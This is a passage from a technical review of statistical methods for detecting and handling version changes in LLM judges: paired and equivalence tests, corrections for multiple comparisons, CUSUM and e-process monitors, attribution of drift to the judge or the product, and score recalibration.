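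A monitor based on weighted kappa was less efficient. At the same false-alarm rate, it detected the 133-point shift from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 with a power of 0.77 on 20 essays and 0.93 on 50. Its power would probably be lower for smaller shifts. Sunkavalli added these tests after the preregistered analyses and ran them on one set of essays, so a team should estimate the standard deviation from its own items before choosing a sample size.

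### Noise between runs of one version

A judge whose verdicts vary between runs will differ from its successor on some items by chance. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning a model changed the correctness of 1.3% of items, and running it on another type of chip changed 2.7%. The number of changed items alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is worse. One compressed version changed 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points of accuracy, a drop that was highly statistically significant because roughly 1,240 items got worse and 1,040 got better.

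Run-to-run noise doesn't bias McNemar's test, because random changes are equally likely in both directions. If noise added ten changed items to version B's 26, five each way, the split would go from 26 to 0 to 31 to 5, and p would rise to about 0.00001, which is still very strong evidence. Noise matters more when the change is small. If it raises the share of items that change correctness from 10% to 14%, detecting a 5-point fall takes about 440 items instead of 310.

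Averaging repeated runs reduces this noise. If each version scores every item K times, Wang's decomposition gives

variance of the average difference = (item variance + run variance / K) / n

Item variance is how much the true difference between versions varies from item to item, and run variance comes from the randomness of both versions' replies. On a coding benchmark of 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. These figures come from models that answer questions, and a judge at temperature 0 usually has less noise for averaging to remove. If the averaged verdicts are not simply pass or fail, a t-test or permutation test replaces McNemar's.

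If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same item, even one changed verdict proves that the judge has changed. A test is still needed to tell whether the average change would extend to other items of the same kind. Repeated runs on the anchors can't show this, because they measure only the variance between runs.

For measures such as the overlap between two shortlists, noise always makes the versions look less alike, so zero change is the wrong baseline. The team should run the old version twice and use the difference between those runs as the baseline for the difference between old and new. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* treats a ranking as changed only if the two versions agree with each other less than each agrees with its own repeat run. Comparing two runs of the same version also tests the team's software. If these comparisons often show "significant" changes, the procedure is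 faulty.

### Showing that two versions are interchangeable

A non-significant difference does not show that two versions are equivalent, since a small sample can miss a large change. Some published validations overlook this, including *PersonalAI 2.0* (2026), a preprint on question-answering agents. It used McNemar's test to compare its judge with human raters, found no significant difference in 14 of 15 comparisons, and treated this as validation of the judge. For one baseline system, it called the judge's evaluations "statistically equivalent" to human ones. The test can show only whether the judge is more lenient or stricter than the raters on average, and a high p-value doesn't rule out either. The paper's average kappa of 0.88 is better evidence for its judge.

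In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the versions differ by at least a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter to the team, so the team needs evidence to conclude that they are equivalent. The team sets m before seeing the results and then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference. If the whole interval lies between −m and +m, the team can treat the versions as equivalent on that measure. This is the same as running two one-sided tests (often called TOST) at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin.

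The result of an equivalence test also depends on which quantity is tested. For version B, the 90% interval for the change in agreement runs from about −4.2 to +4.2 points, so B passes with a margin of 5 points. The interval for its change in pass rate is −17 to −9 points, which lies entirely outside that margin, so B fails the same test. A team that tested only agreement would conclude that it could swap the versions, and the pass rate on its dashboard would then drop by 13 points.

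A difference can also be real but within the margin. For the two Opus versions, the interval for the change in weighted kappa was −0.021 to −0.001, which excluded zero but extended 0.001 past Sunkavalli's margin of 0.02. With a margin of 0.03, the same decline would have counted as real but too small to matter.

The margin therefore needs a justification that doesn't depend on the results. One option is to base it on the decisions the team makes from the scores. A team that blocks a release when the pass rate falls by 3 points can't tolerate a judge whose own scoring may have shifted by 3 points. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) instead sets the margin as a fraction of the natural variation among human annotators. This keeps the requirement realistic, but inconsistent raters would widen the margin, so the team should set it using earlier labels. Singh audited 16 published claims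 that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

A margin calculated after the results are known supports a weaker conclusion than one set in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would have passed, and calls these margins "exclusion bounds". Its data rule out an effect of 0.143 SD or more from giving both judges the same facts, but they don't show that a smaller effect would be harmless.

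Equivalence takes many items to establish. If the true change in agreement is zero, 80% power requires

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × share of items that change / m²

If 10% of items change correctness, this gives about 340 items for a 5-point margin and 2,100 for a 2-point margin. The sample sizes in Singh's published tables are too low because they use 0.84 in place of 1.28. The estimate can miss the margin on either side, so those sample sizes give a power of about 60%, not the stated 80%. For a typical compressed model on the MMLU benchmark, the table lists 2,164 items but should list about 3,000.

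### Many rubrics, strata and version pairs

Teams usually run more than one test. Testing a judge on five criteria and four topics takes 20 comparisons for each new version. If nothing has changed and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Judging the Judges* reports seven McNemar tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and the same calculation for seven tests gives 30%.

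The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 20 needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Holm's method gives the same protection but detects more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Yang and colleagues used it for their 18 comparisons of neighbouring judges.

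Tests on the same items are often related, because an update that makes a judge stricter on one criterion may make it stricter on others. A permutation test can account for this. For five version pairs, each round of random sign flips produces five average shifts, and the analyst records only the largest. An observed shift counts as significant if it exceeds 99% of these recorded values. This threshold keeps the probability of any false alarm among the five at 1%. All five shifts in *LLM Judges as Raters* passed this test.

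When a team screens many strata for closer inspection, it may accept a few false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported changes. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of m p-values is at most k × 0.05 / m, then reports the results with the k smallest p-values. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* applied it to 11 results. Gemma's shift towards strictness had a p-value of about 0.045 and was not significant after the correction, so the paper calls its direction only suggestive.

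If the team needs a single decision about the new version, it can combine the strata. Kübler and colleagues compare a pooled McNemar test, which adds up the changes from all strata, with a test of the largest standardised drop in any one stratum. The pooled test is better when an update affects everything slightly, and the largest-drop test is better when an update affects only one stratum. Pooling can also hide changes in opposite directions, as the average did for Gemma. The team can reasonably run both tests and act on either result, but each test should then use a 2.5% threshold.

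Equivalence tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the team will adopt the new version only when every criterion passes, because any single failure blocks adoption. But this rule lowers the overall power. With five independent criteria and 80% power on each, an unchanged version would pass all five only 33% of the time.

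## Monitoring continuously with a controlled false-alarm rate

Paired tests suit a team that compares two judge versions once, on items chosen in advance. But a provider can change a model at any time, so the team has to keep checking. If it runs an ordinary 5% test after every new score and acts on the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm is far above 5%.

### Why a repeated 5% test gives too many false alarms

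Every test gives chance another opportunity to produce a significant result, and one such result is enough to raise the alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly the risk grows when doctors test the accumulating results of a trial at regular intervals and the two treatments are equally good:

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
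|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten independent tests would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Pocock's figure is 19% because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. A monitor that uses only new data each week has no such overlap, so its 52 tests over a year have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm. A rolling test, which uses only the most recent scores (for example, the latest 50), has a similar problem because windows that don't overlap are independent.

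The last row holds because the margin that the test allows shrinks as fast as the average settles down when data accumulate. Measured in standard errors, the average therefore keeps fluctuating and will eventually cross any fixed limit. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, shows that this is also a practical problem. In its simulations with 10,000 observations, even the least affected of the stopping rules it examined gave more than twice the intended rate of false alarms.

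Pocock's remedy is to make each test stricter. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the p-value that triggers an alarm must be below 0.0158 if there are five tests, or below 0.0075 if there are 20. This works if the team fixes the number of tests in advance. A team that re-scores its whole anchor set every week for a year could use the Bonferroni correction, which requires a p-value below about 0.001. Version B, which turned 26 passes into fails and no fails into passes, would still trigger an alarm at once. The remedy doesn't work for a monitor that checks after every score and has no end date, because there is no fixed number of tests to correct for.

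### Control charts, CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

Manufacturers' standard tool for continuous monitoring is the control chart. The simplest kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a new measurement lies more than three standard deviations from the baseline. If the measurements are normally distributed, this happens by chance about once in 370 observations, as SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* explains. For a judge, the measurement could be the average gap between its scores and the human labels on a few anchors each day.

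A Shewhart chart uses only the latest measurement, so it is slow to detect small shifts. If the judge becomes harsher by one standard deviation of the daily figure, that figure has only about a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit each day, and detection takes 44 days on average.

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) reacts faster because it adds up small deviations. To look for a harsher judge, the team first expresses each day's average gap x as a number of standard deviations below the baseline:

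z = (baseline − x) / standard deviation

It then updates a running sum S, which starts at zero:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + z − k)

The allowance k stops ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the chart signals a shift when S exceeds a limit h, which JMP's *Statistical Details for CUSUM Control Charts* calls the decision interval. Suppose k is 0.5 and the first five daily values of z are 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6. S is then 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. None of these z values would stand out on a Shewhart chart, but S is rising. A lasting shift of one standard deviation adds 0.5 a day to S on average, so with h set to 5 the alarm comes after about ten days, compared with 44 on the Shewhart chart. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects a more lenient judge.

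The Page–Hinkley test is a close relative that doesn't need a baseline from the user. It compares each score x with the average of all scores so far:

new m = old m + (x − average so far − δ)

alarm if m − (lowest m so far) > λ

δ is a small allowance like k, and λ is the threshold. This form detects a rise, and swapping x and the average detects a fall. The CapyMOA library sets δ to 0.005 and λ to 50 by default. On judge scores between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.15 adds at most 0.145 to the sum at each step, so the sum would take at least 345 scores to cross the default threshold. It would usually take longer, because the running average moves towards the new level. A team therefore has to choose a threshold that suits the scale of its scores.

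Both methods depend on assumptions that judge scores can violate. The documentation for Menelaus, another drift-detection library, describes Page–Hinkley as a detector of changes in a normally distributed signal. Scores from a judge that gives most answers a 3 or a 4 aren't normally distributed, so the false-alarm rate may differ from the intended one. An error in the estimated baseline or standard deviation has the same effect.

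As SAS describes, users commonly choose a CUSUM chart's h and k to obtain a suitable average run length, the expected number of samples before the chart signals. This is weaker than controlling the probability of a false alarm, because the chart will eventually raise one even if the judge never changes. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a standard approximation gives an average of about 940 observations between false alarms in one direction, which may be acceptable.

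A team can instead set the threshold by simulation, using scores from a period when nothing changed, but the false-alarm rate may miss its target if the simulation is inaccurate. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li set thresholds this way for two classical detectors, aiming for false alarms in about 10% of unchanged streams. On new unchanged streams, Page–Hinkley raised false alarms in 11.7%, a gap that chance could explain, but Shiryaev–Roberts raised them in 26.7%.

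### A bet against an unchanged judge

An e-process limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair and the gambler should expect no profit, so a large profit is evidence of a change.

For Li's version, recall that each anchor has a frozen human label h, that the current judge gives it a score y, and that the gap is g = (y − h + 1) / 2. Scores and labels lie between 0 and 1, so the gap does too. To look for a harsher judge, the monitor works as follows:

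1. Calculate the baseline q, the original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set.
2. Start with wealth of 1.
3. Choose a bet b for the next anchor, using only the results of earlier ones.
4. Draw an anchor at random, have the current judge score it, and calculate its gap g.
5. Update the wealth:

   new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × (q − g))

6. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm. Otherwise, return to step 3.

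The first four anchors might look like this, with a baseline of 0.5 and a constant bet of 1:

| Human label | Judge's score | Gap | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1.125 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.875 | 0.984 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 1.250 | 1.230 |

If the judge hasn't changed, the average of q − g is zero, so the average factor is 1 for any bet chosen before the result is known. The bet must also be small enough that the wealth can't become negative. The worst result for this gambler is a gap of 1, so b can be at most 1 / (1 − q), which is 2 in the example.

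Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false alarm:

probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

Suppose α is 5%, so the threshold is 20. If the wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time with an unchanged judge, the gambler could stop there and end with more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 on average. That is more than the gambler started with, which is impossible in a fair game. The argument doesn't depend on how many anchors the judge has scored, so it covers every possible stopping time, and it doesn't require the scores to be normally distributed.

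*Bayes with No Shame* (2026) compares the two approaches on simulated tosses of a fair coin. Ordinary tests at the 5% level, run after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses, gave at least one false alarm in 16.5% of 10,000 runs. An e-process with the same nominal limit gave a false alarm in 3.1%.

### How quickly the bet pays off

Suppose the judge's scores drop by 0.15. The gap is half the difference between judge and human, shifted up, so the average gap falls by 0.075, from 0.5 to 0.425. With a bet of 1, the wealth grows by a factor of about 1.075 per anchor. Ignoring noise, the number of anchors needed to reach a threshold is

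n = ln(threshold) / ln(1.075)

This gives about 42 anchors for a threshold of 20 and about 64 for a threshold of 100. Noise slows the growth of the gambler's wealth, because a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves a net loss of 1%. If individual gaps have a standard deviation of 0.15, the typical number of anchors rises to about 50 for the lower threshold and 75 for the higher one.

The higher threshold applies to Li's first dataset. Li runs two bets for each rubric, one to detect a harsher judge and one to detect a more lenient judge. With R rubrics, there are 2R bets, so Li sets the threshold at 2R/α to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at α. For five rubrics and a limit of 10%, the threshold is 10 / 0.1 = 100.

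A constant bet of 1 is only for illustration. Li sets b to roughly the average of the past deviations from the baseline divided by the average of their squares, so the bet is larger when earlier anchors deviated consistently in one direction. After a long quiet period, the average of past deviations is close to zero and new evidence takes time to move it, so an e-process that has run for a year may react more slowly than one that began last week. CUSUM largely avoids this problem because its sum can't fall below zero. Li's streams all changed after 60 anchors or fewer, so they don't show how large the delay would be after thousands.

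Being able to look at any time also reduces statistical power. In one setting examined by *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026), an ordinary test with a fixed sample detected a true effect 90% of the time, while a representative e-process detected it only 44% of the time. The paper also reports that methods of this kind often need nearly twice the sample to match the ordinary test. Because the paper proposes a rival method, there was some reason to choose a setting that was hard for e-processes. However, *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), which favours e-processes, also notes that a method designed for a known schedule of tests can be more powerful. Where monitoring has a fixed end, a team may be able to lower the threshold. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) bases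 the threshold on the highest value that an e-process reaches within a set period.

A team that re-scores all its anchors once a week may therefore do better with the simpler correction for 52 planned tests, which also lets it compare old and new scores on each anchor. Li's bet compares each gap with the overall average, so differences between anchors add noise. A bet on the difference between the judge's new and original scores for the same anchor should need fewer anchors, though Li didn't test this.

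### Telling a changed judge from a changed product

The anchor monitor can't measure product quality, so Li adds a second e-process to detect a drop in the quality of live outputs. A cheap judge scores every item, and the main judge, a stronger model, scores a random share of them. The monitor uses the difference between the two scores on those items to correct for the cheap judge's errors. It treats the main judge's scores as correct, even though that judge may itself have changed. If the main judge becomes harsher, the product appears to get worse, which can trigger a false product alarm.

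Li's attribution rule deals with this by waiting. After a product alarm, the team doesn't assign a cause until the product has handled a further W items, the guard window. The rule then gives one of three verdicts:

| Anchor alarm | Product alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | No | Judge |
| No, or only after the guard window | Yes | System |
| Yes, before the end of the guard window | Yes | Judge |

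"System" here means the product. If both the product and the judge have changed, the correct verdict under this rule is "judge", because the team can't trust the product alarm until it has dealt with the judge. A real decline in the product can therefore go unreported for a while. Since a "judge" verdict isn't evidence that the product is fine, the team should respond to one by investigating the product with a judge it still trusts.

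The rule works only if the anchor monitor is fast enough. A change in the judge may eventually trigger both alarms, and the verdict is wrong if the product alarm comes more than W items before the anchor alarm. If the judge scores one anchor for every five live items, it takes 320 live items to get through the 64 anchors from the example above. With one anchor for every 20 live items, it takes 1,280, and a product monitor that reads many of the distorted scores may well have raised its alarm long before then.

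A more sensitive product monitor makes the rule more likely to attribute a judge change to the product by mistake. Li varied the monitor's sensitivity while keeping one anchor per five items and a guard window of 50. The share of judge changes misattributed in this way rose from 3% with the least sensitive monitor to 33% with the most sensitive. A team that makes its product monitor more sensitive therefore has to score anchors more often or wait longer before assigning a cause.

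A longer guard window only delays the verdict on a real product problem. It doesn't raise the anchor monitor's false-alarm rate, because Ville's inequality bounds that rate over any waiting time. A window of 300 items lasts about 43 minutes for a service that handles 10,000 items a day, and three days for one that handles 100.

### Li's experiments on two datasets

Li tested the method on HelpSteer2, which contains chat answers that humans rated on five rubrics such as helpfulness and correctness, and on TL;DR, which contains summaries of online posts that humans rated on four rubrics. Each dataset supplied 1,498 items. The main judge was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the cheap one was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Li simulated streams of 1,200 items, with any change occurring at item 300, and repeated each condition 60 times. In the main setup, the judge scored one anchor, drawn from a pool of 200, for every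 five live items. Each monitor had a false-alarm limit of 10%.

Li tested the two judge changes mentioned earlier, the switch to the more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash and the stricter prompt. The prompt told the judge to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. On the helpfulness rubric, the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the average score by 0.064, and the stricter prompt lowered it by more than twice as much.

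The next table compares the e-process with two alternatives that use the same anchor scores: a rolling z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every anchor with no correction, and Page–Hinkley with a threshold set on 60 unchanged streams. Each cell gives the HelpSteer2 result first and the TL;DR result second.

| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Replaced model detected | Stricter prompt detected |
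|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test's false alarms are expected given Pocock's figures, since the test had up to 240 chances to raise one in each stream. Its detection rates are below 100% because in the remaining runs it had already raised an alarm before anything changed. Page–Hinkley is a more informative comparison, since an uncorrected test is easy to beat. It also kept false alarms low, but it missed most of the small shifts from the replaced model. Another drawback in practice is that the team would first need unchanged streams to choose its threshold.

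Elsewhere, Li reports that the e-process detected the replaced model in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR. The 97% in the table probably means two of the 60 alarms on HelpSteer2 came before the change and so were false. Detection was not especially fast, with a median delay of 498 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or about 100 and 110 anchors. For the stricter prompt, the medians were 370 and 205 items.

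The stricter prompt is the real test of attribution because it lowers the scores and can set off the product alarm. Li ran it 60 times on each dataset with an unchanged product and 60 times with one that had also got worse. The correct verdict was "judge" in all 120 runs.

| Guard window | Correct on HelpSteer2 | Correct on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| 50 items | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| 150 items | 102 of 120 | 119 of 120 |
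| 300 items | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |

The preprint's text gives the last result as 240 of 240, but its table contains 120 runs. Results were better on TL;DR because the stricter prompt lowered scores more on summaries, so the change showed up sooner in the anchors. In every wrong case, the rule attributed the change to the product.

Attribution failed in most runs when Li used too few anchors. With a set of 50 and one anchor for every 20 items, an artificial drop of 0.25 in the judge's scores led to a "system" verdict in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With the same settings, the replaced model was detected in only four of 60 runs on each. Li concludes that both the size of the set and the rate of scoring matter. The results clearly support the conclusion about the rate. On HelpSteer2, with a set of 200 anchors, the median delay fell from 830 items to 430 when the judge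 scored one anchor for every five items instead of every 20. But wherever Li changed the size of the set, the rate changed too, so the separate effect of size is unknown. A larger set should represent live items better, but it doesn't provide more evidence per item if the judge scores anchors at the same rate.

The main setup cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge score every live item. The cheap judge accounted for 12.5 percentage points of this, the sample of live items for 30, and the anchors for 20. A cheaper setup cost 21% but missed most product declines. Even the main setup detected only 41 of 60 product declines on HelpSteer2, compared with 56 of 60 on TL;DR. It detected almost none when the decline affected mathematics answers or the complexity and verbosity rubrics. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product is unchanged.

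### What the simulations leave untested

Li collected each judge's scores once and drew the streams for all 60 runs in each condition from the same 1,498 items. The runs show how much the result depends on which items happen to arrive, but they cover only two judge changes, one model replacement and one stricter prompt, both with Google's models. *Who Drifted* is also a single-author preprint, and nobody else appears to have repeated its attribution tests.

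Li describes the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as a silent version bump, but Pro and Flash are different product lines, and a provider would be unlikely to swap one for the other behind a single alias. The resulting shift was still small compared with several of those between successive judge versions in other studies, so the test may not have been unrealistically easy.

The test with the replaced model also provides little evidence about attribution, because a more lenient judge can hardly set off a product monitor that reacts only to falling scores. Li acknowledges that the test's design partly explains why it produced no wrong "system" verdicts. A lenient judge can also hide a real decline, so the team has to check the product separately even when the anchors reveal that the judge has changed.

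Li's simulation used stored scores, so an unchanged judge gave an anchor exactly the same score every time and the baseline was exact. A live judge's scores, however, vary between runs, so a baseline calculated from a single run will be slightly wrong. If the e-process runs for long enough, this error may cause a false alarm. Averaging several runs reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

A small tolerance would be safer. The gambler then bets that the gap has fallen by more than some amount e:

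new wealth = old wealth × (1 + b × (q − e − g))

Setting e to 0.01, which corresponds to 0.02 on the judge's own scale, lowers the factor in the earlier example from 1.075 to 1.065. Reaching a threshold of 100 then takes 74 anchors instead of 64, a modest increase in exchange for ignoring changes too small to matter. Li's proof still applies as long as the true baseline is within e of the estimate.

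### Monitors that continue to use human labels

Li's product monitor combines a cheap judge with a stronger one using a method from independent work, *Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025). The paper proves that an e-process keeps its false-alarm guarantee when a model's predictions replace most of the expensive labels, provided that a random sample of true labels corrects the predictions. In one test, the researchers monitored a model that identifies forest types from map data, with true labels for about 0.5% of cases. When they gradually corrupted the labels to imitate drift, their method raised the alarm much sooner than one that used only the labelled cases. A third method used the predictions without correction and raised the alarm before the error rate had passed the limit. A team that treats its judge's scores as human verdicts risks the same kind of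 false alarm.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, applied a related idea to language models in a paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They extended a method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which ignores harmless changes in the data and raises an alarm only when errors increase by more than a set tolerance. At each step, their monitor receives one item with a true label and 15 without. A second language model supplies the missing labels, and the true labels correct its average error. The alarm condition is

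lower bound on average error since launch > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The upper bound allows for uncertainty in the baseline, which Li's stored scores made unnecessary.

In the main test, a small model answered multiple-choice and similar questions, and the researchers added harder ones from step 200. The average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for the older method, which used only the true labels. The alarm came earlier when a better model supplied the missing labels, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small Qwen model. False alarms stayed below the target throughout, but Zhang and colleagues generally allowed a 25% chance of one, and a stricter limit would have delayed the alarms.

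The method also averages errors over the whole period since launch, so it is slow to detect a late change. Suppose the error rate jumps from 10% to 30% and the tolerance is 5 points. The average passes 15% about 100 steps after the jump if the jump comes at step 300, but about 1,000 steps after it if the jump comes at step 3,000. Restarting the monitor shortens the delay, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

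This approach is most useful for automated judges because its guarantee doesn't depend on the quality of the labelling model. If a judge supplied the missing labels and its provider replaced it, the human labels would correct the new judge's errors as they had the old one's, as long as the same version scored both the labelled and unlabelled items at each step. A worse judge would make the monitor slower to detect a real decline in the product, but it wouldn't make the product falsely appear to decline.

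Such a monitor needs a continuing supply of human labels, about 500 by the time of the alarm in the main test. It also wouldn't reveal that the judge had changed. Li's method can detect a change in the judge and needs human labels only for the anchors, but it relies on the judge to assess the product. A team that already labels 100 fresh items a week could use them to monitor the product as Zhang and colleagues propose, and run the anchor e-process to monitor the judge. Neither paper tested this combination.

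## Recalibrating, re-scoring or withdrawing a changed judge

After a judge changes, a team shouldn't put the old and new versions' scores on the same chart. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* proposes a rule for what to do next. If only the severity changed, the team calibrates by converting scores from one version's scale to the other's. If the ranking changed, the team re-scores the old items with the new version or keeps using the old one. If the new version's scores no longer separate good items from bad ones, the team withholds that version.

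### The compatibility test

To choose among these actions, the team has both versions score a small anchor set that includes clean and flawed items, which takes about 200 calls. The team then makes three checks in a fixed order and acts on the first one the new version fails.

| Check | The new version fails if | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | It gives more than half the items the same score, or its separation is below 0.30 | Withhold it |
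| Ranking | Tau between the versions is lower than tau between two runs of either version | Re-score, or keep the old version |
| Severity | The versions fall on opposite sides of the pass mark for more than 10% of items | Calibrate |

Resolution should be checked first, because a judge's scores are easy to predict when they are nearly all the same. For the Mistral upgrade, a conversion fitted on 40 anchors cut the average error in predicting the new scores from 0.63 to 0.06 points. The error was this small because the new Mistral gave nearly every proposal the same score, and the conversion only had to predict that score.

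Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing data from their three open-weight upgrades, so those upgrades can only illustrate the rule. The two commercial pairs are a fairer test because the researchers fixed the thresholds before calling those judges. The rule recommended calibration for both pairs, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they later inspected the data. On the wider sample for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a conversion fitted on the anchors reduced disagreement about the pass mark from 33% to 19%. The DeepSeek pair had no wider sample.

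However, these blind tests left out the ranking check. GPT-5.5 would have failed it, because tau between the versions was 0.85 on the anchors, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between runs of one version. The Qwen upgrade fails it too, although Zhang and Yang treat that upgrade as mainly a change in severity. All four upgrades with repeated runs fail, so a team that followed the table literally would not have calibrated in any of them. The check detects any change in the ranking, but the team needs to know whether the change is large enough to matter. The team could set a tolerance in advance, such as how much more of a shortlist an upgrade may replace than a rerun would. For GPT, a rerun replaced 18% of the shortlist and the new version replaced 27%.

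About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full set's verdict for judges that were working well, but results near a threshold were less reliable. GPT's disagreement on the anchors was 12.5%, close to the 10% limit, and smaller subsets gave the same verdict as the full set only about 70% of the time. A team with a borderline result should score a wider sample before acting on it.

The test also doesn't show which version is better. Gemma 4 ranked proposals differently from Gemma 3 but agreed more closely with human reviewers, so re-scoring with Gemma 4 would have been the better choice. If an upgrade agrees less with human reviewers, the team should keep the old version for as long as the provider offers it.

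### Converting scores to another scale

A team can convert scores to the old judge's scale, which keeps a dashboard continuous, or to the human scale. The methods are the same. Suppose that a judge and human raters score five essays out of 100:

| Essay | Human | Judge | Mean offset | Linear equating | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| B | 75 | 45 | 65 | 60 | 65 |
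| C | 65 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| D | 85 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 80 |
| E | 80 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Error | | 22.1 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 7.1 |

The error is the square root of the mean squared difference from the human scores.

A mean offset adds the difference between the two averages, here 70 − 50 = 20, to every score. Linear equating also matches the spread:

converted score = human mean + (human SD / judge SD) × (judge's score − judge's mean)

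The human standard deviation is twice the judge's, so the formula becomes 70 + 2 × (score − 50). Equipercentile mapping replaces each judge score with the human score of the same rank, so the judge's lowest score becomes 45 and the second lowest becomes 65. This can stretch some parts of the scale more than others. All three methods leave essay B below essay C, although the human raters preferred B.

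In Sunkavalli's *LLM Judges as Raters*, equipercentile mapping had the smallest error only on the essays used to fit it. Sunkavalli also tested the methods on 400 ENEM essays not used for fitting, and repeated this for 200 random splits. Without correction, the judges' average error was 191 points out of 1,000. An offset reduced it to 167 points with 10 anchor essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. With 100 anchors, linear equating reduced it to 154 points, and equipercentile mapping only to 178. The intervals for the offset and linear equating overlap, so the linear method's advantage is uncertain.

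Sunkavalli attributes the equipercentile result to overfitting, but there is another likely reason. If a conversion gives the judge's scores the human mean and spread, its error is

human SD × √(2 − 2r)

where r is the correlation between judge and human scores. A straight line chosen to minimise the error gives

human SD × √(1 − r²)

On the ENEM essays, the human standard deviation is about 180 and r averages about 0.52, so the formulas give 176 and 154, very close to the reported 178 and 154. So the study's "linear equating" was probably a line of the second kind, which, unlike the method in the example, doesn't match the spreads.

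The choice between an error-minimising line and matching the spread depends on how the team uses the scores. An error-minimising line is best for individual scores, but it bunches them around the average and can distort the share above a pass mark. Matching the spread tends to keep that share right. At a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite, one of the harshest judges, wrongly failed 14% of all essays and wrongly passed 14% after equipercentile mapping, so its overall pass rate was about right. After an offset correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so its pass rate was about 6 percentage points too high.

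The offset was still a large improvement, since the uncorrected judge had wrongly failed 56% of essays. But it left 26% on the wrong side of the pass mark, and Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study should make pass/fail decisions unassisted. Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference, a single human score per essay. In one set of English essays scored by two trained raters, one rater wrongly failed only 4% by the other's standard, compared with 11% to 86% for the uncorrected judges.

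Calibration worked better for averages. Calibrating each version on 100 essays reduced the spurious 133-point decline between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to an average of 0.1 points across many simulated calibrations. A single calibration could be off by up to about 13 points in either direction, so a real change smaller than that would remain uncertain.

Sunkavalli added all these tests after the preregistered analyses. The corrections also apply only to the task and rubric used to estimate them. When the judges gave the same ENEM essays one overall score instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by −0.79 to +0.41 human standard deviations, depending on the judge.

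### Why a conversion can't repair a ranking

An increasing conversion keeps items in their old order. In the earlier example of swapped weights, it would leave paper A above paper C, even though the new judge ranks C higher. A decreasing conversion would correct this pair but would also reverse every pair on which the two judges agree.

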